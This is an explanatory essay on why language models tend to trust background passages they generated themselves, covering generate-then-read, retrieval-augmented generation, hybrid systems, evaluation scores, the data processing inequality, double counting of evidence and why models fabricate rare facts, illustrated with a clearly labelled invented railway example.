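# Why language models believe background text they wrote themselves

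## How a language model answers a question from a passage

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It can answer a factual question from what it learned in training or from a passage supplied with the question. The passage may be an extract from an encyclopedia, or the model may write it. In one common technique, the model first writes a short background text on the question and then answers with that text in view. This often improves the answers, but the background text can contain false statements, and several models have repeated them even when they were also given a genuine document with the right answer. Saying that a model "believes" such a passage means only that its answer agrees with the passage, and implies nothing about an inner state of conviction.

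### Predicting the next token

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the previous words. In practice, it predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In the textbook's example, the text "So long and thanks for" is followed by "all" with probability 0.44 and "the" with probability 0.33. The software around the model then picks either the most probable token (greedy decoding) or a random one in proportion to the probabilities (sampling). It adds that token to the end of the text and runs the model again. Once "all" has been added, the most probable next token is "the", at 0.77. The process repeats until the text is complete.

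A language model answers a question the same way it continues any other text, by predicting the next word. If a text asks who wrote *The Origin of Species* and ends with a cue for an answer, a good model gives "Charles" a high probability of coming next. Once "Charles" is added to the text, "Darwin" becomes the likely continuation. The model's training text contains many questions followed by their answers, and developers usually train the model further on instructions and suitable responses.

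A model's weights (the numbers that training adjusted) stay fixed while it answers. Everything else that can affect the next token has to be in the text so far. The stretch of text a model can take in at once is its context window, which in current models holds tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens, sometimes more.

After a model writes two hundred words about a railway, those words are in its context window as tokens when it predicts the next one, in the same form as words that a user typed or a search engine supplied. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the transformer, the network design behind most current language models, describes the model as taking in its previously generated symbols as additional input. Nothing except the tokens themselves carries over from the writing, so the model would compute the same predictions if a person had put the same tokens in the same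 places.

*An Introduction to Transformers* (2023) explains that in models that generate text, a new token does not change the internal representations of earlier tokens. This saves computation because the model can reuse its earlier work. It also means that later tokens can contradict a false sentence earlier in the text, but they cannot change its representations to mark it as false.

### Role markers and wording

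Labels can set a model's own text apart. Chat systems insert markers to show whether each part of the text belongs to the system's instructions, the user or the assistant. Jurafsky and Martin show how the instructions and the user's question reach the model as a single string containing these markers. In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) placed identical messages under each of the three labels in 25 open-weight models. In 13 of them, the internal representations separated the message under the assistant label from the other two. When asked who wrote the message, only seven of the models reliably recognised the assistant's messages as their own. The messages did not have to be the model's own writing, so the experiment measures sensitivity to the label rather than to true authorship.

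The label on a claim can considerably affect how readily a model challenges it. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) planted a wrong claim in a model's own reasoning and asked the model to check its work. They then presented an exact copy of the claim as a user's message, a tool's output or a stored memory. With the outside label, models openly identified and rejected the claim more often, by 23 to 93 percentage points, and the increase was statistically significant in 10 of 12 combinations of model and task. The label did not cause all of this increase, because the copy also separated the claim from the surrounding text. When the team tested the two effects separately in one model, each accounted for part of the gain. The models also often reached the right final answer without mentioning the error, so the result is more about open correction than accuracy.

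Wording is the other sign that a model wrote a text itself. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct read replies to the same 20 prompts from itself and from four other models. Its next-token predictions were more certain while it read its own replies, even without role markers, and the assistant marker strengthened the effect. The base model (the same network before it was trained to be an assistant) showed no such gap, and neither did assistant models of about two billion parameters. The effect grew with model size, and the tested models are well behind the current frontier, so it may be larger in today's frontier models.

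How the system builds the prompt determines which of these cues remain when a model answers from a background passage. If the model writes the passage and the answer in one continuous reply, the passage appears under the assistant marker. Many systems instead copy the finished passage into a new prompt, next to the question. The passage then appears under the user marker or no marker, as an encyclopedia page would, and its wording is the only cue left.

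### What the weights hold

Parametric knowledge is the knowledge a model can draw on from its trained weights, also called parameters, alone. Researchers test it by asking the model a question and supplying no other text. The model's output is called a closed-book answer. The term comes from *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, in which Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) trained models to answer questions without access to outside text. *Pre-training Language Models with Deterministic Factual Knowledge* (2022) compares the task to a student's closed-book exam.

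A language model can't always reproduce what was in a text it trained on. *NanoKnow* (2026) tested this on nanochat, a family of open models whose training text is available for inspection. Larger versions answered more questions correctly without a passage, but every version improved sharply when given a passage containing the answer, even though the passage came from its training text. The relative gain was smaller for larger models. So a passage can be useful even when the information in it is, in some sense, already inside the model.

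Closed-book answers can also be false. If the weights hold nothing useful about where a railway had its workshops, the model still assigns probabilities to the names of towns, and the software still picks one. A false statement that a model presents as fact is called a fabrication or, more commonly but less exactly, a hallucination. It can have the same grammar and tone as a true statement.

### Three ways to supply a passage

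The model that receives the question and any passages, and produces the answer, is the reader. Systems differ in what they hand to it.

In retrieval-augmented generation, a search component called the retriever selects the pieces of text that best fit the question, called retrieved passages, from a collection of documents, very often Wikipedia. The name comes from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020). *When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2022) used the simplest version, which joins the retrieved text to the question and gives both to the reader model. With retrieval, people can inspect the documents, correct them and replace them when the world changes. One drawback is that most retrievers work with blocks of about 100 words rather than whole articles, so a passage may start or stop in the middle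 of a sentence.

A system can also skip the search. A language model acting as generator writes a background text about the question, and the reader answers from that text. This is the generate-then-read method of Yu, Iter and colleagues (2022), in *Generate Rather Than Retrieve*. They first prompt the model to "Generate a background document to answer the given question." They then put the result in a second prompt under the heading "Passage" and repeat the question, without mentioning where the passage came from. When the same model is both generator and reader, the passage is self-generated. Mallen and colleagues class the method as parametric, which is accurate because every fact in the passage comes from the generator's weights.

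A hybrid system gives the reader both retrieved and generated passages. *Blinded by Generated Contexts* (Tan et al., 2024) writes the answer as a function of (*q*, *R*) for retrieval alone, (*q*, *G*) for generation alone, and (*q*, *R*, *G*) for a hybrid, where *q* is the question, *R* the retrieved passages and *G* the generated ones. A hybrid is meant to let each source fill the other's gaps. But if *R* and *G* disagree, the reader has to resolve the conflict, and the basic method provides no rule for doing so.

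### Keeping score

Most of the experiments use questions with short answers and score the answers by exact match. An answer scores 1 if it is identical to an entry on a list of acceptable answers and 0 otherwise, after a clean-up that typically removes differences in capitals, punctuation and articles. This method is easy to compute and objective, but rather harsh, because the right name inside a full sentence scores 0. A correct answer also scores 1 whether the model got it from the passage, from its weights or by luck.

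Studies in this area often use two question sets, Natural Questions and TriviaQA. Natural Questions consists of queries that people typed into Google, with answers that human annotators found in Wikipedia. Quiz enthusiasts wrote the questions in TriviaQA. The commonly used test sets contain 3,610 questions for Natural Questions and 11,313 for TriviaQA. Yu and colleagues count an average of 1.79 acceptable answers per question in Natural Questions and 14.02 in TriviaQA, which includes alternative names. A correct answer in an unexpected form is therefore more likely to be marked wrong in Natural Questions. Natural Questions also contains many questions whose answers change over time.

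Another measure, perplexity, applies to the passage rather than the answer and expresses how surprising its text is to a particular model. *N-Grams and Language Models* (Singh, 2023) defines it as the *N*th root of the inverse of the product of the token probabilities, where *N* is the number of tokens. Suppose a model reading from left to right gives the three tokens of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, so the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it faced four equally likely tokens at each step. Less probable tokens raise the perplexity. If the probabilities were 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16, the product would be 1/512 and the perplexity would be 8.

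Low perplexity means that a text is predictable, and a familiar falsehood can easily have lower perplexity than an obscure fact. Perplexity also depends on the model as well as the text, since another model would assign different probabilities. Because generation favours tokens to which the model assigns high probability, a model's own output tends to have low perplexity for that model.

### An invented example: the Ostrel Valley Railway

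The following case is made up, including the railway, the towns and both passages. The question is: in which town did the Ostrel Valley Railway build its locomotives? In this fictional world the correct answer is Corrand. A hybrid system asks a model for a background text and gets this generated passage:

> The Ostrel Valley Railway built its locomotives in the town of Marlby, where it had its headquarters and its busiest station. The Marlby works employed several hundred people at its peak, and its locomotives became known for their reliability on the valley's steep gradients.

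The retriever, searching a local history, supplies this retrieved passage:

> Ostrel Valley Railway. offices, which stayed at Marlby. Engines were another matter. Land there was dear, and from the outset the company had turned these out at Corrand, eleven miles down the line, in sheds that had once held wool. Carriages came from an outside firm until 1884, when the directors

The system then gives the question and both passages to the model that wrote the passage about the Marlby works. Under exact match, the answer "Corrand" scores 1 and "Marlby" scores 0.

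The generated passage is made up but contains a true detail, that the railway had its headquarters at Marlby. Its first sentence turns the words of the question into a statement and ends with the answer. The answer Corrand is harder to reach, because the reader has to connect "these" with engines, engines with locomotives, and "the company" with the railway in the title, all in a fragment that begins and ends mid-sentence. The evidence is still there, and a careful person who knew where each passage came from would have little trouble choosing, but the prompt may not include that information.

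Tan and colleagues gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models real pairs of conflicting passages, one generated and one retrieved, and found that the models usually followed the generated one, even when it was wrong. A model that answers "Marlby" might do so because its weights already favoured that answer, and it would have given it without the passage. The generated passage may instead be easier to use, in which case an equally fluent false passage by a human author should mislead the model just as often. Or the model may be influenced by the familiarity of its own phrasing. More than one of these explanations may be true, but they call for different fixes. Making the retrieved passage clearer would help if the model favours fluent prose, but would help much less if the error is already in its weights.

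## Writing a background passage first: what it gains and why it adds no evidence

Models often answer more accurately when they write a background passage first, which is why researchers adopted the technique. The gain is puzzling because a model that has written two hundred words about the Ostrel Valley Railway has no more information about the railway than before.

The idea is slightly older than generate-then-read. In *Generated Knowledge Prompting for Commonsense Reasoning* (2022), Liu and colleagues had GPT-3 write relevant background, then supplied it as extra input for commonsense questions. *Recitation-Augmented Language Models*, by Sun and colleagues, appeared within weeks of generate-then-read. In its method, recitation, a model reproduces relevant text from memory before answering. With generate-then-read, Yu and colleagues applied the idea to factual questions and compared it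 directly with retrieval. They report that earlier work on such questions had used generated text only to improve search queries.

### Two prompts and a sum

Yu and colleagues used a version of InstructGPT, a 2022 model with 175 billion parameters, for both steps of generate-then-read. The first prompt asked for a background document "from Wikipedia". The model had no access to Wikipedia, so the phrase could only steer it towards encyclopedic prose. The team had asked 30 computer science students to write prompts and tested them on 200 questions. The "from Wikipedia" prompt scored highest, at 66.0%, while "Retrieve a Wikipedia article to address the posed question" scored 59.5%, although both prompts make the model do the same thing.

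One version of the second prompt begins "Refer to the passage below", which is an instruction to rely on the text. A reader that follows a false passage under this prompt is partly following that instruction.

Yu and colleagues describe the method with a formula:

*p*(*a* | *q*) = Σᵢ *p*(*a* | *dᵢ*, *q*) × *p*(*dᵢ* | *q*)

Here *q* is the question, *a* is an answer and *dᵢ* is one of the passages the model could write. *p*(*dᵢ* | *q*) is the probability that the model writes that passage, and *p*(*a* | *dᵢ*, *q*) is the probability that the model answers *a* after reading it. The sum runs over every possible passage, so each one affects the answer's probability in proportion to how likely the model is to write it.

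Nobody can compute this sum because there are far too many possible passages, so the basic method uses a single passage instead. In theory this should be the most probable passage, but the experiments used greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at each step and can miss the most probable passage.

Keeping only the most probable passage can change the answer. Suppose a model asked about the railway could write only three passages. One names Marlby as the town and has probability 0.4. The other two name Corrand, in different words, and have probability 0.3 each. The reader repeats the town in its passage nine times out of ten and otherwise gives the other town. Summing over all three passages gives Corrand a probability of 0.58 and Marlby 0.42. A system that keeps only the most probable passage will instead answer "Marlby" with probability 0.9, which favors the less likely answer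 and overstates the model's confidence in it.

Li, Hu and colleagues (2024) report an example in *Evaluating Self-Generated Documents for Enhancing Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Large Language Models*. They asked Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model, in which sport Sarah FitzGerald was a world champion in the 1990s. The correct answer is squash. When they requested a formal document with headings, the model wrote about a rowing champion who won a title in the mixed coxed four in 1997, and then answered "Rowing". When they requested formal prose without headings, it wrote about a squash player and answered "Squash". The weights were the same both times, and the answer depended on which passage the model wrote.

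By the rules of probability, the full sum in the formula equals the probability of the answer given the question. If a model's direct answers matched that sum, writing passages and averaging over them would change nothing. Averaging can help only because real models are inconsistent and answer differently when they go by way of a passage.

### Accuracy with a single passage

The main test was zero-shot, so the prompts contained no worked examples and the model had no further training for the task. Alongside Natural Questions and TriviaQA, the team used WebQuestions (WebQ), a set of questions collected from Google's search suggestions. The table gives the percentage of exact matches.

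| What InstructGPT read before answering | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | WebQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20.9 | 57.5 | 18.6 |
| Its own passage | 28.0 | 59.0 | 24.6 |
| Passage found by BM25 | 19.7 | 52.2 | 15.8 |
| Passage found by Contriever | 18.0 | 51.3 | 16.6 |
| Passage found by DPR | 29.1 | 53.8 | 20.2 |
| Text found by Google search | 28.8 | 58.8 | 20.4 |

BM25 is a traditional search method that matches words. Contriever and DPR compare numerical representations of the question and the passage, and DPR's developers had trained it on these same question sets.

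The self-generated passage added 7.1 points on Natural Questions, 1.5 on TriviaQA and 6.0 on WebQ, an average of about 4.9. Yu and colleagues report an average gain of 6.9 in their text, but the table containing these results doesn't support that figure, and neither does a second table in their appendix, where the gains average about 5.2.

Even the gain of 4.9 may slightly overstate the method's benefit. At least two of the three reading prompts limited the answer to "just one entity", while the prompt without a passage had no such limit. Under exact match, shorter answers alone could account for part of the gain. The score with a self-generated passage also varied with the reading prompt, from 22.7 to 26.4 on WebQ, and the table shows the average across the three prompts.

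The method's advantage over retrieval is less impressive than it looks because retrieval supplied only one passage per question. InstructGPT did worse with a passage from BM25 or Contriever than with no passage on all three question sets, and the same was true of DPR on TriviaQA. A single retrieved passage often doesn't help, and DPR's top result contained an accepted answer for only 44.6% of Natural Questions. A generated passage at least stays on the subject of the question, and Yu and colleagues found that readers also extract answers from it more easily. Compared with Google, the strongest search system here, the method was slightly behind on Natural Questions, level on TriviaQA and ahead on WebQ.

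Fact-checking gave similar results. A self-generated passage raised accuracy on FEVER, a set of claims to judge true or false, from 77.6% to 80.4%, but text from Google raised it to 82.9%.

### Writing several passages

A search engine can return ten different documents, but a model that writes ten passages on one question tends to repeat itself, even when random sampling varies the wording. Yu and colleagues therefore devised a method that pushes the model to vary the content too.

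The system starts with a set of training questions, each paired with a document that the model wrote or a search engine found. A language model turns each pair into a list of 12,288 numbers, and similar pairs get similar lists. A standard algorithm, K-means, uses these lists to sort the pairs into clusters, one for each passage the system needs. To write a passage, the system draws five pairs from one cluster and places them in the prompt as examples, followed by the new question. It repeats this for each cluster. Different examples lead the model to write about different sides of the question.

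Ten passages written this way contained an accepted answer for 70.9% of Natural Questions, up from 66.2% with random sampling. When the team drew the five examples from the whole collection instead of using the clusters, the figure was 69.2%, so much of the improvement probably comes from having examples in the prompt rather than from the clustering.

The reader in these experiments was a separate, smaller model with three billion parameters, which the team trained on each question set. With ten generated passages, it scored 71.6 on TriviaQA and 54.4 on WebQ, compared with 66.3 and 50.8 with ten passages retrieved by DPR. On Natural Questions, it scored lower with generated passages (45.6) than with retrieved ones (50.1), which Yu and colleagues attribute mainly to questions whose answers change over time. The reader did best when given both kinds of passage, scoring on average 5.7 points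 higher than with retrieved passages alone and 4.4 higher than with generated passages alone.

That result is a good argument for hybrid systems, but the reader was trained on thousands of questions with known answers. Such training can teach a reader how much to rely on the passages it gets. A general-purpose model given the same mixture in a prompt has not had comparable training.

The method also needs a large generator. Yu and colleagues tried four sizes of InstructGPT, from 150 million to 175 billion parameters, and only the largest wrote passages that beat retrieval. They estimate that generating ten passages per question becomes more expensive than retrieval after roughly 2,400 questions. Retrieval has a large initial cost because the system must process all of Wikipedia once, but each later question adds little.

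Su, Patwary and colleagues (2023), in *Context Generation Improves Open Domain Question Answering*, stayed closer to the original sum. Their model writes several passages, answers once from each, and takes a majority vote. Passages the model is more likely to write appear more often in the sample and so get more votes, which approximates the weighting in the formula. When asked who had a number one hit in the 1980s with "Hold On to the Nights", the model answered Ross Bagdasarian without a passage. It then wrote two passages about Richard Marx and one about Kim Wilde, and the majority answer was Marx, which is correct.

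With eight passages per question, a 530-billion-parameter model's score rose from 55.3 to 68.6 on TriviaQA and from 23.0 to 42.0 on Natural Questions. These gains are far larger than those of Yu and colleagues, but not all of them come from the passages. The prompts also contained ten solved questions, chosen for their similarity to the new one, each with a real Wikipedia extract. Voting across several passages also helped, and in one configuration it raised accuracy from 36.3% with one passage to 45.7%.

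A vote across the passages removes occasional errors, such as the stray passage about Kim Wilde, but not an error that the weights make likely, because most of the passages will contain it.

### How the gain has held up

InstructGPT is long obsolete, and newer models answer more questions correctly without help. Later studies still find gains, though they are less regular.

Li and colleagues had Qwen2.5-32B write passages with the clustering method and then use those passages to answer 500 questions from each of four sets. HotpotQA requires combining facts from several sources, and ELI5 asks for long explanations. The score for both measures word overlap between the model's answer and a reference answer.

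| What Qwen2.5-32B read | TriviaQA | FEVER | HotpotQA | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 52.0 | 77.2 | 32.9 | 26.8 |
| One passage of its own | 49.6 | 83.8 | 34.4 | 26.0 |
| Ten passages of its own | 56.6 | 88.8 | 37.2 | 24.4 |
| Wikipedia passages | 52.6 | 66.8 | 36.3 | 26.7 |
| Own and Wikipedia passages together | 57.6 | 87.0 | 39.1 | 24.7 |

Ten passages raised the score on three of the four sets and lowered it on ELI5. A single passage lowered the TriviaQA score below what the model got without one. With 500 questions, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about four points in either direction, so the small differences could be chance, but the rise of 11.6 points on FEVER almost certainly isn't. The TriviaQA pattern also fits the argument about the sum, since ten passages give a better sample of what the model knows than one does.

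Adding Wikipedia passages to the self-generated ones raised the average over the four sets only from about 51.8 to 52.1. Li and colleagues got slightly better results by varying the style. Mixing loose, conversational self-generated passages with unchanged Wikipedia passages averaged 52.9, and having a language model first rewrite the Wikipedia passages in that style raised the average to 53.6. The rewriting was meant to keep the retrieved facts the same, so this small gain suggests that the reader model uses evidence better when all of it is in the same style.

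The source of the passages mattered much more. When Li and colleagues kept the 32-billion-parameter reader but had a 3-billion-parameter model write the passages, the TriviaQA score fell to 39.6. The reader would have scored 52.0 if it had ignored them.

Results also varied between model families. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 47.4 with Wikipedia passages and 45.5 with the best style of self-generated passage. GPT-4o mini averaged 51.9 with Wikipedia passages and did better, at 54.1, with the best self-generated style.

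Yu, Heyman and colleagues reached a more sceptical conclusion in *A Reality Check of Inference-Time Context Augmentation Methods* (October 2026). They tested seven open-weight models with 1 to 72 billion parameters on three datasets, including MedQA, where each item describes a patient and asks a multiple-choice question. In the condition closest to generate-then-read, the model wrote a sentence of additional knowledge about one sentence of the description. The team inserted the new sentence after the original and had the model answer the question. They repeated this for every sentence of the description and averaged the results.

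These self-explanations raised accuracy on MedQA in five of the seven models, by 0.3 to 3.7 percentage points, and lowered it in the two Llama models, by 3.3 and 4.3 points. The smallest model, OLMo-1b, gained the most, rising from 21.2% to 24.9%. But inserting only blank space raised the same model to 24.7%, so the content of its explanations is very unlikely to have caused the gain.

Yu, Heyman and colleagues suspected that some gains came from merely disturbing the model. A model that gets most questions wrong has more wrong answers to correct than right answers to spoil, so even random changes to its answers can raise its score. Their test measures the margin, which is the log-probability of the correct option minus that of the best-scoring wrong option. The answer is right when the margin is positive, and each inserted sentence shifts the margin. The test keeps the size of every shift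 but picks its direction by coin toss, then counts how many answers become right and how many become wrong. Repeating this 1,000 times gives the range of results to expect from shifts with no consistent direction. A method passes if it corrects more answers than that range allows and doesn't spoil more than it allows.

On MedQA, only Qwen-72b's self-explanations passed, and its gain of 0.3 points was the smallest of the five. Across all three datasets, 6 of 21 combinations of model and dataset passed.

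A model can fail the test and still improve its score. Self-explanations corrected 5.9% of Gemma-27b's answers and spoiled 3.4%, for a net gain of 2.5 points, but the model failed because more answers were spoiled than coin tosses would spoil. The gain is still good for someone who cares only about the total score, but it is less reassuring for someone deciding whether to trust a particular answer, because the inserted text also makes some correct answers wrong.

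In the experiment, the models wrote their explanations without seeing the question or the answer options, to keep the explanations from simply stating the answer. In generate-then-read, by contrast, the model writes the passage for the question and usually includes an answer. The 2026 results may therefore understate the effect of a targeted passage, and they do not measure its main danger, which is that the model commits to a wrong answer while writing.

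None of these studies tested a reasoning model, which is trained to write out a long chain of thought before it answers. Many current models are reasoning models, and their chains of thought may already give them much of the benefit that InstructGPT got from a background passage. It is unclear how much a separate passage would still help them.

### Why the passage is not a new witness

A retrieved passage brings in information from outside the model. Somebody looked at company records or talked to old employees and wrote down what they found, and the retriever delivered a piece of it. The model computes a self-generated passage from its weights, the prompt and, if it samples, random numbers. The random numbers have nothing to do with railways, and the prompt contains only the question and an instruction, so any truth in the passage about where the company built its engines was already in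 the weights.

In information theory, the mutual information between two things measures how much learning one of them reduces uncertainty about the other. No computation on a piece of data can increase its mutual information with anything else, a theorem called the data processing inequality. In symbols, *I*(*t*(*X*); *Y*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *Y*), where *X* is the data, *t* is the computation and *Y* is the thing to find out. When a model writes its own background passage, *X* is the weights together with the question, *t* is the writing and *Y* is the true answer. An ideal reasoner who already had full use of the weights would therefore learn nothing about the true answer from the passage.

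The scores in the tables moved even though the background passages added no evidence, because language models are not ideal reasoners. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) develops a version of information theory for observers with limited abilities. Its standard example is a set of intercepted messages in code. In the classical theory, the coded messages contain all the information in the plain text, because unlimited computation could decode them. An observer without that much computing power can't use the messages until they are decoded, even though decoding adds no information.

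Their definition starts with a set *V* of prediction rules, which are the only rules the observer can apply. Each rule assigns probabilities to the possible answers, either with the data in view or without it. A rule's average surprise is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the answer that turned out to be true. Let *H* be the lowest average surprise that any rule in *V* can achieve. The usable information in *X* about *Y* is then

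*I*ᵥ(*X* → *Y*) = *H*ᵥ(*Y*) − *H*ᵥ(*Y* | *X*),

the amount by which seeing *X* reduces the observer's surprise. If *V* includes every possible rule, this equals ordinary mutual information. If *V* is limited, computation can increase it, and the data processing inequality no longer holds. *Data Checklist* (2024) puts the point carefully: transforming an input creates no new information and can only make existing information more usable.

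A model's weights may store a fact that the model fails to give when asked directly but produces when it writes a paragraph on the subject. Yu and colleagues suggest this when they argue that writing a document is closer to what the model did in training than giving a bare answer is. Writing the passage also gives the model more steps of computation before it answers.

Usable information can be negative for a single question. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that the model would then do better to ignore the input. Suppose a model gives Corrand a probability of 0.4 without a passage and 0.1 after reading its own passage about Marlby. The passage provides log₂(0.1) − log₂(0.4) = −2 bits of usable information.

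Xu and colleagues prove that usable information, averaged over many questions, can't fall below zero. But the proof assumes that the observer can choose the best rule in a set, and that the set always includes the option of ignoring the data. A language model isn't guaranteed to ignore a passage in its prompt, even when that would be best. This is how Qwen2.5-32B could score lower on TriviaQA with one of its own passages than with none.

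Whether the passage adds evidence depends on who reads it. The model that wrote it is only rereading its own testimony, but a person who knows nothing about the railway gets the opinion of a model that is often right. A different model can also learn from a passage if a stronger model wrote it and supplied facts that the reader lacks. In the 2026 experiments, Yu, Heyman and colleagues also inserted explanations by a more capable model, GPT-5.4-Mini. These raised accuracy on MedQA in six of the seven models by 2.0 to 9.3 points, in every case more than the models' own explanations did.

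### Counting one source twice

A made-up calculation shows what goes wrong when a model treats its own passage as a separate source. Suppose the only candidates are Marlby and Corrand. The model's weights give Marlby, the wrong answer, a probability of 0.6 and Corrand 0.4. The model writes a passage that places the works at Marlby. The retriever supplies one that places them at Corrand, and retrieved passages of this kind are right 80% of the time.

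The correct calculation leaves out the self-generated passage, because the starting probability of 0.6 for Marlby already reflects everything in it. A retrieved passage would point to Corrand 20% of the time if the true answer is Marlby and 80% of the time if it is Corrand. Multiplying each starting probability by the matching figure gives 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 for Marlby and 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 for Corrand. Marlby's share of the total is 0.12 / 0.44, or about 0.27, so the model should switch its answer to Corrand.

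Now suppose the model treats its self-generated passage as an independent source that is also 80% reliable. Marlby gets 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.096, and Corrand gets 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.064. Marlby's share is 0.096 / 0.16 = 0.6, the same as before the model read either passage, so it answers "Marlby". The good evidence has no effect because the model's own opinion was counted twice, once as a belief and again as a document.

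More self-generated passages make the problem worse. If they all point to Marlby and the reader counts each as independent, while still seeing the same retrieved passage, its belief in Marlby grows as follows.

| Self-generated passages counted as independent sources | Belief in Marlby |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 0.96 |

The majority vote of Su and colleagues avoids this mistake as long as readers interpret it correctly. Eight votes out of eight for Marlby show that the weights strongly favour Marlby, but they are not eight separate confirmations of that answer.

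Writing the passage can improve the model's recall, and the earlier results suggest that this happens often. When it does, the calculation should start from the better figure instead of 0.6 and still count it only once. If the model recalls more while writing and its belief in Marlby rises to 0.7, the retrieved passage brings it down to about 0.37, and "Corrand" is still the more likely answer. The belief would have to start above 0.8 for Marlby to remain more likely after a contrary source that is 80% reliable.

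Retrieved passages are not fully independent either. If the model trained on the same local history, its starting belief already reflects that book to some extent, so using the full 80% counts some of the evidence twice. Two retrieved passages may also repeat an error from the same source. Independence is a matter of degree, and a passage the model wrote from its own weights is not independent of those weights at all.

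This arithmetic sets a standard for how much each passage should influence a language model's answer, though models don't carry it out when they answer. A model can meet the standard only if it can tell where each passage came from, and the basic reading prompt doesn't include that information.

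## How a fabrication enters a passage and carries itself forward

The invented passage about the Ostrel Valley Railway goes wrong at the word "Marlby", and all its later details about the Marlby works depend on that word. A model that lacks the town's name could leave it out or state that it is missing. Training makes a guess more likely than either, and once the guess is in the text, it affects every sentence that follows.

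### Why models guess on rare facts

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

Their explanation starts with pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. Even if that text contained no errors, the model would produce some. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn from examples, but nothing about a person's name reveals their birthday. If the model can't tell true birthdays from false ones, it will sometimes write false ones.

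Kalai and colleagues make this precise by comparing writing with an easier task, which is to sort statements into valid ones and errors. Any language model can do the sorting: it counts a statement as valid if it gives that statement more than a certain probability. On a test made up half of valid statements and half of errors, they prove that

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − |*V*| / |*E*| − *δ*.

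Here |*V*| and |*E*| are the numbers of possible valid and erroneous statements, and *δ* measures how badly calibrated the model's probabilities are. *δ* is usually small after pretraining. The middle term is also tiny, because each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones. A model that misclassifies 10% of birthday statements as valid or erroneous must therefore write false ones at least about 20% of the time.

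Language models make the most errors on rare facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This reasoning uses an old statistical estimate. The supplement to the 2026 *Nature* version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, explains that the share of observations that occur exactly once estimates the chance that the next observation will be new. So if many facts appear only once in the training text, many others probably never appear in it.

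Later training could teach a model to say that it doesn't know, but most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for abstaining. A guess with a 20% chance of being right therefore earns 0.2 points on average, more than abstaining. According to OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, fabrications are not inevitable, because a model can abstain. Abstaining is probably harder in a background passage, because the prompt asks for an encyclopedic document about the question, and encyclopedia writers rarely say that they don't know the answer.

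### How factual the passages are

In *Beyond Factuality*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2023) built CONNER, a system that automatically scores four qualities of a background passage and two of its effects on the answer.

To score factuality, CONNER searches for evidence on each sentence. An entailment model, which judges whether one text supports another, marks the sentence as confirmed, unverified or contradicted. A ranking model trained on Bing searches scores relevance. Coherence has two scores, one based on the perplexity of each sentence and one on how well the sentences follow each other. Informativeness is high when GPT-2, an older language model, gives the passage a low probability given the question. This applies even to false text, so "Chicago" would score higher than "Washington" as the capital of the United States.

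The other two scores concern the result. Helpfulness measures how much the passage reduces the reader's surprise at the correct answer, compared with randomly chosen passages. Validity measures whether the final answer is right, according to the entailment model. Unlike exact match, it can accept "PRC" for "China".

The team scored passages for 500 questions from Natural Questions. The table shows the results when the generators had no worked examples in their prompts. Factuality and validity are percentages, and relevance runs from 0 to 1.

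| Source of the passage | Confirmed | Contradicted | Relevance | Validity of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPR (retrieved) | 97.8 | 0.0 | 0.75 | 36.9 |
| LLaMA | 94.2 | 1.0 | 0.73 | 42.0 |
| ChatGPT | 83.6 | 2.8 | 0.85 | 43.4 |
| FLAN-T5 | 58.4 | 13.8 | 0.68 | 32.5 |

ChatGPT's passages were less factual than the retrieved ones but led to correct answers more often. Chen and colleagues conclude that lower factuality does little harm to later answers, and that relevance and coherence matter more than small factual mistakes.

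Their figures support a narrower conclusion. The evidence used to check factuality came mainly from Wikipedia, as did DPR's passages, so DPR was almost bound to score well. Most of ChatGPT's shortfall came from sentences the system couldn't verify, and it found few that the evidence contradicted. Relevance can't be the whole explanation either, because LLaMA's passages were slightly less relevant than DPR's and still led to better answers. On a second dataset, which consisted of conversations about Wikipedia topics, ChatGPT's passages did slightly worse than retrieved ones, with a validity of 59.8% against 61.5%.

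The comparison also mixes two kinds of failure. Retrieved passages usually fail because they don't contain the answer, while generated passages usually fail because the answer they contain is wrong. When Chen and colleagues looked only at generated passages, factuality correlated most strongly with valid answers on both sets. The correlations were weak (0.15 and 0.24, where 1 is a perfect correlation) but statistically significant, and none of the other qualities correlated significantly with validity.

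How much an error harms the answer depends heavily on where it is in the passage. Asked who wrote the song "The Glory of Love", LLaMA correctly named Billy Hill and then got details about later recordings wrong, which didn't affect the answer. FLAN-T5's passage wrongly named Irving Berlin, and the answer repeated the mistake. FLAN-T5 made this kind of error often enough that its passages led to worse answers than DPR's did. CONNER's results therefore show that a reader can still answer correctly when a passage gets less important details wrong, but not that it can do so when the passage gets the answer itself wrong, since the team never planted errors and compared the results.

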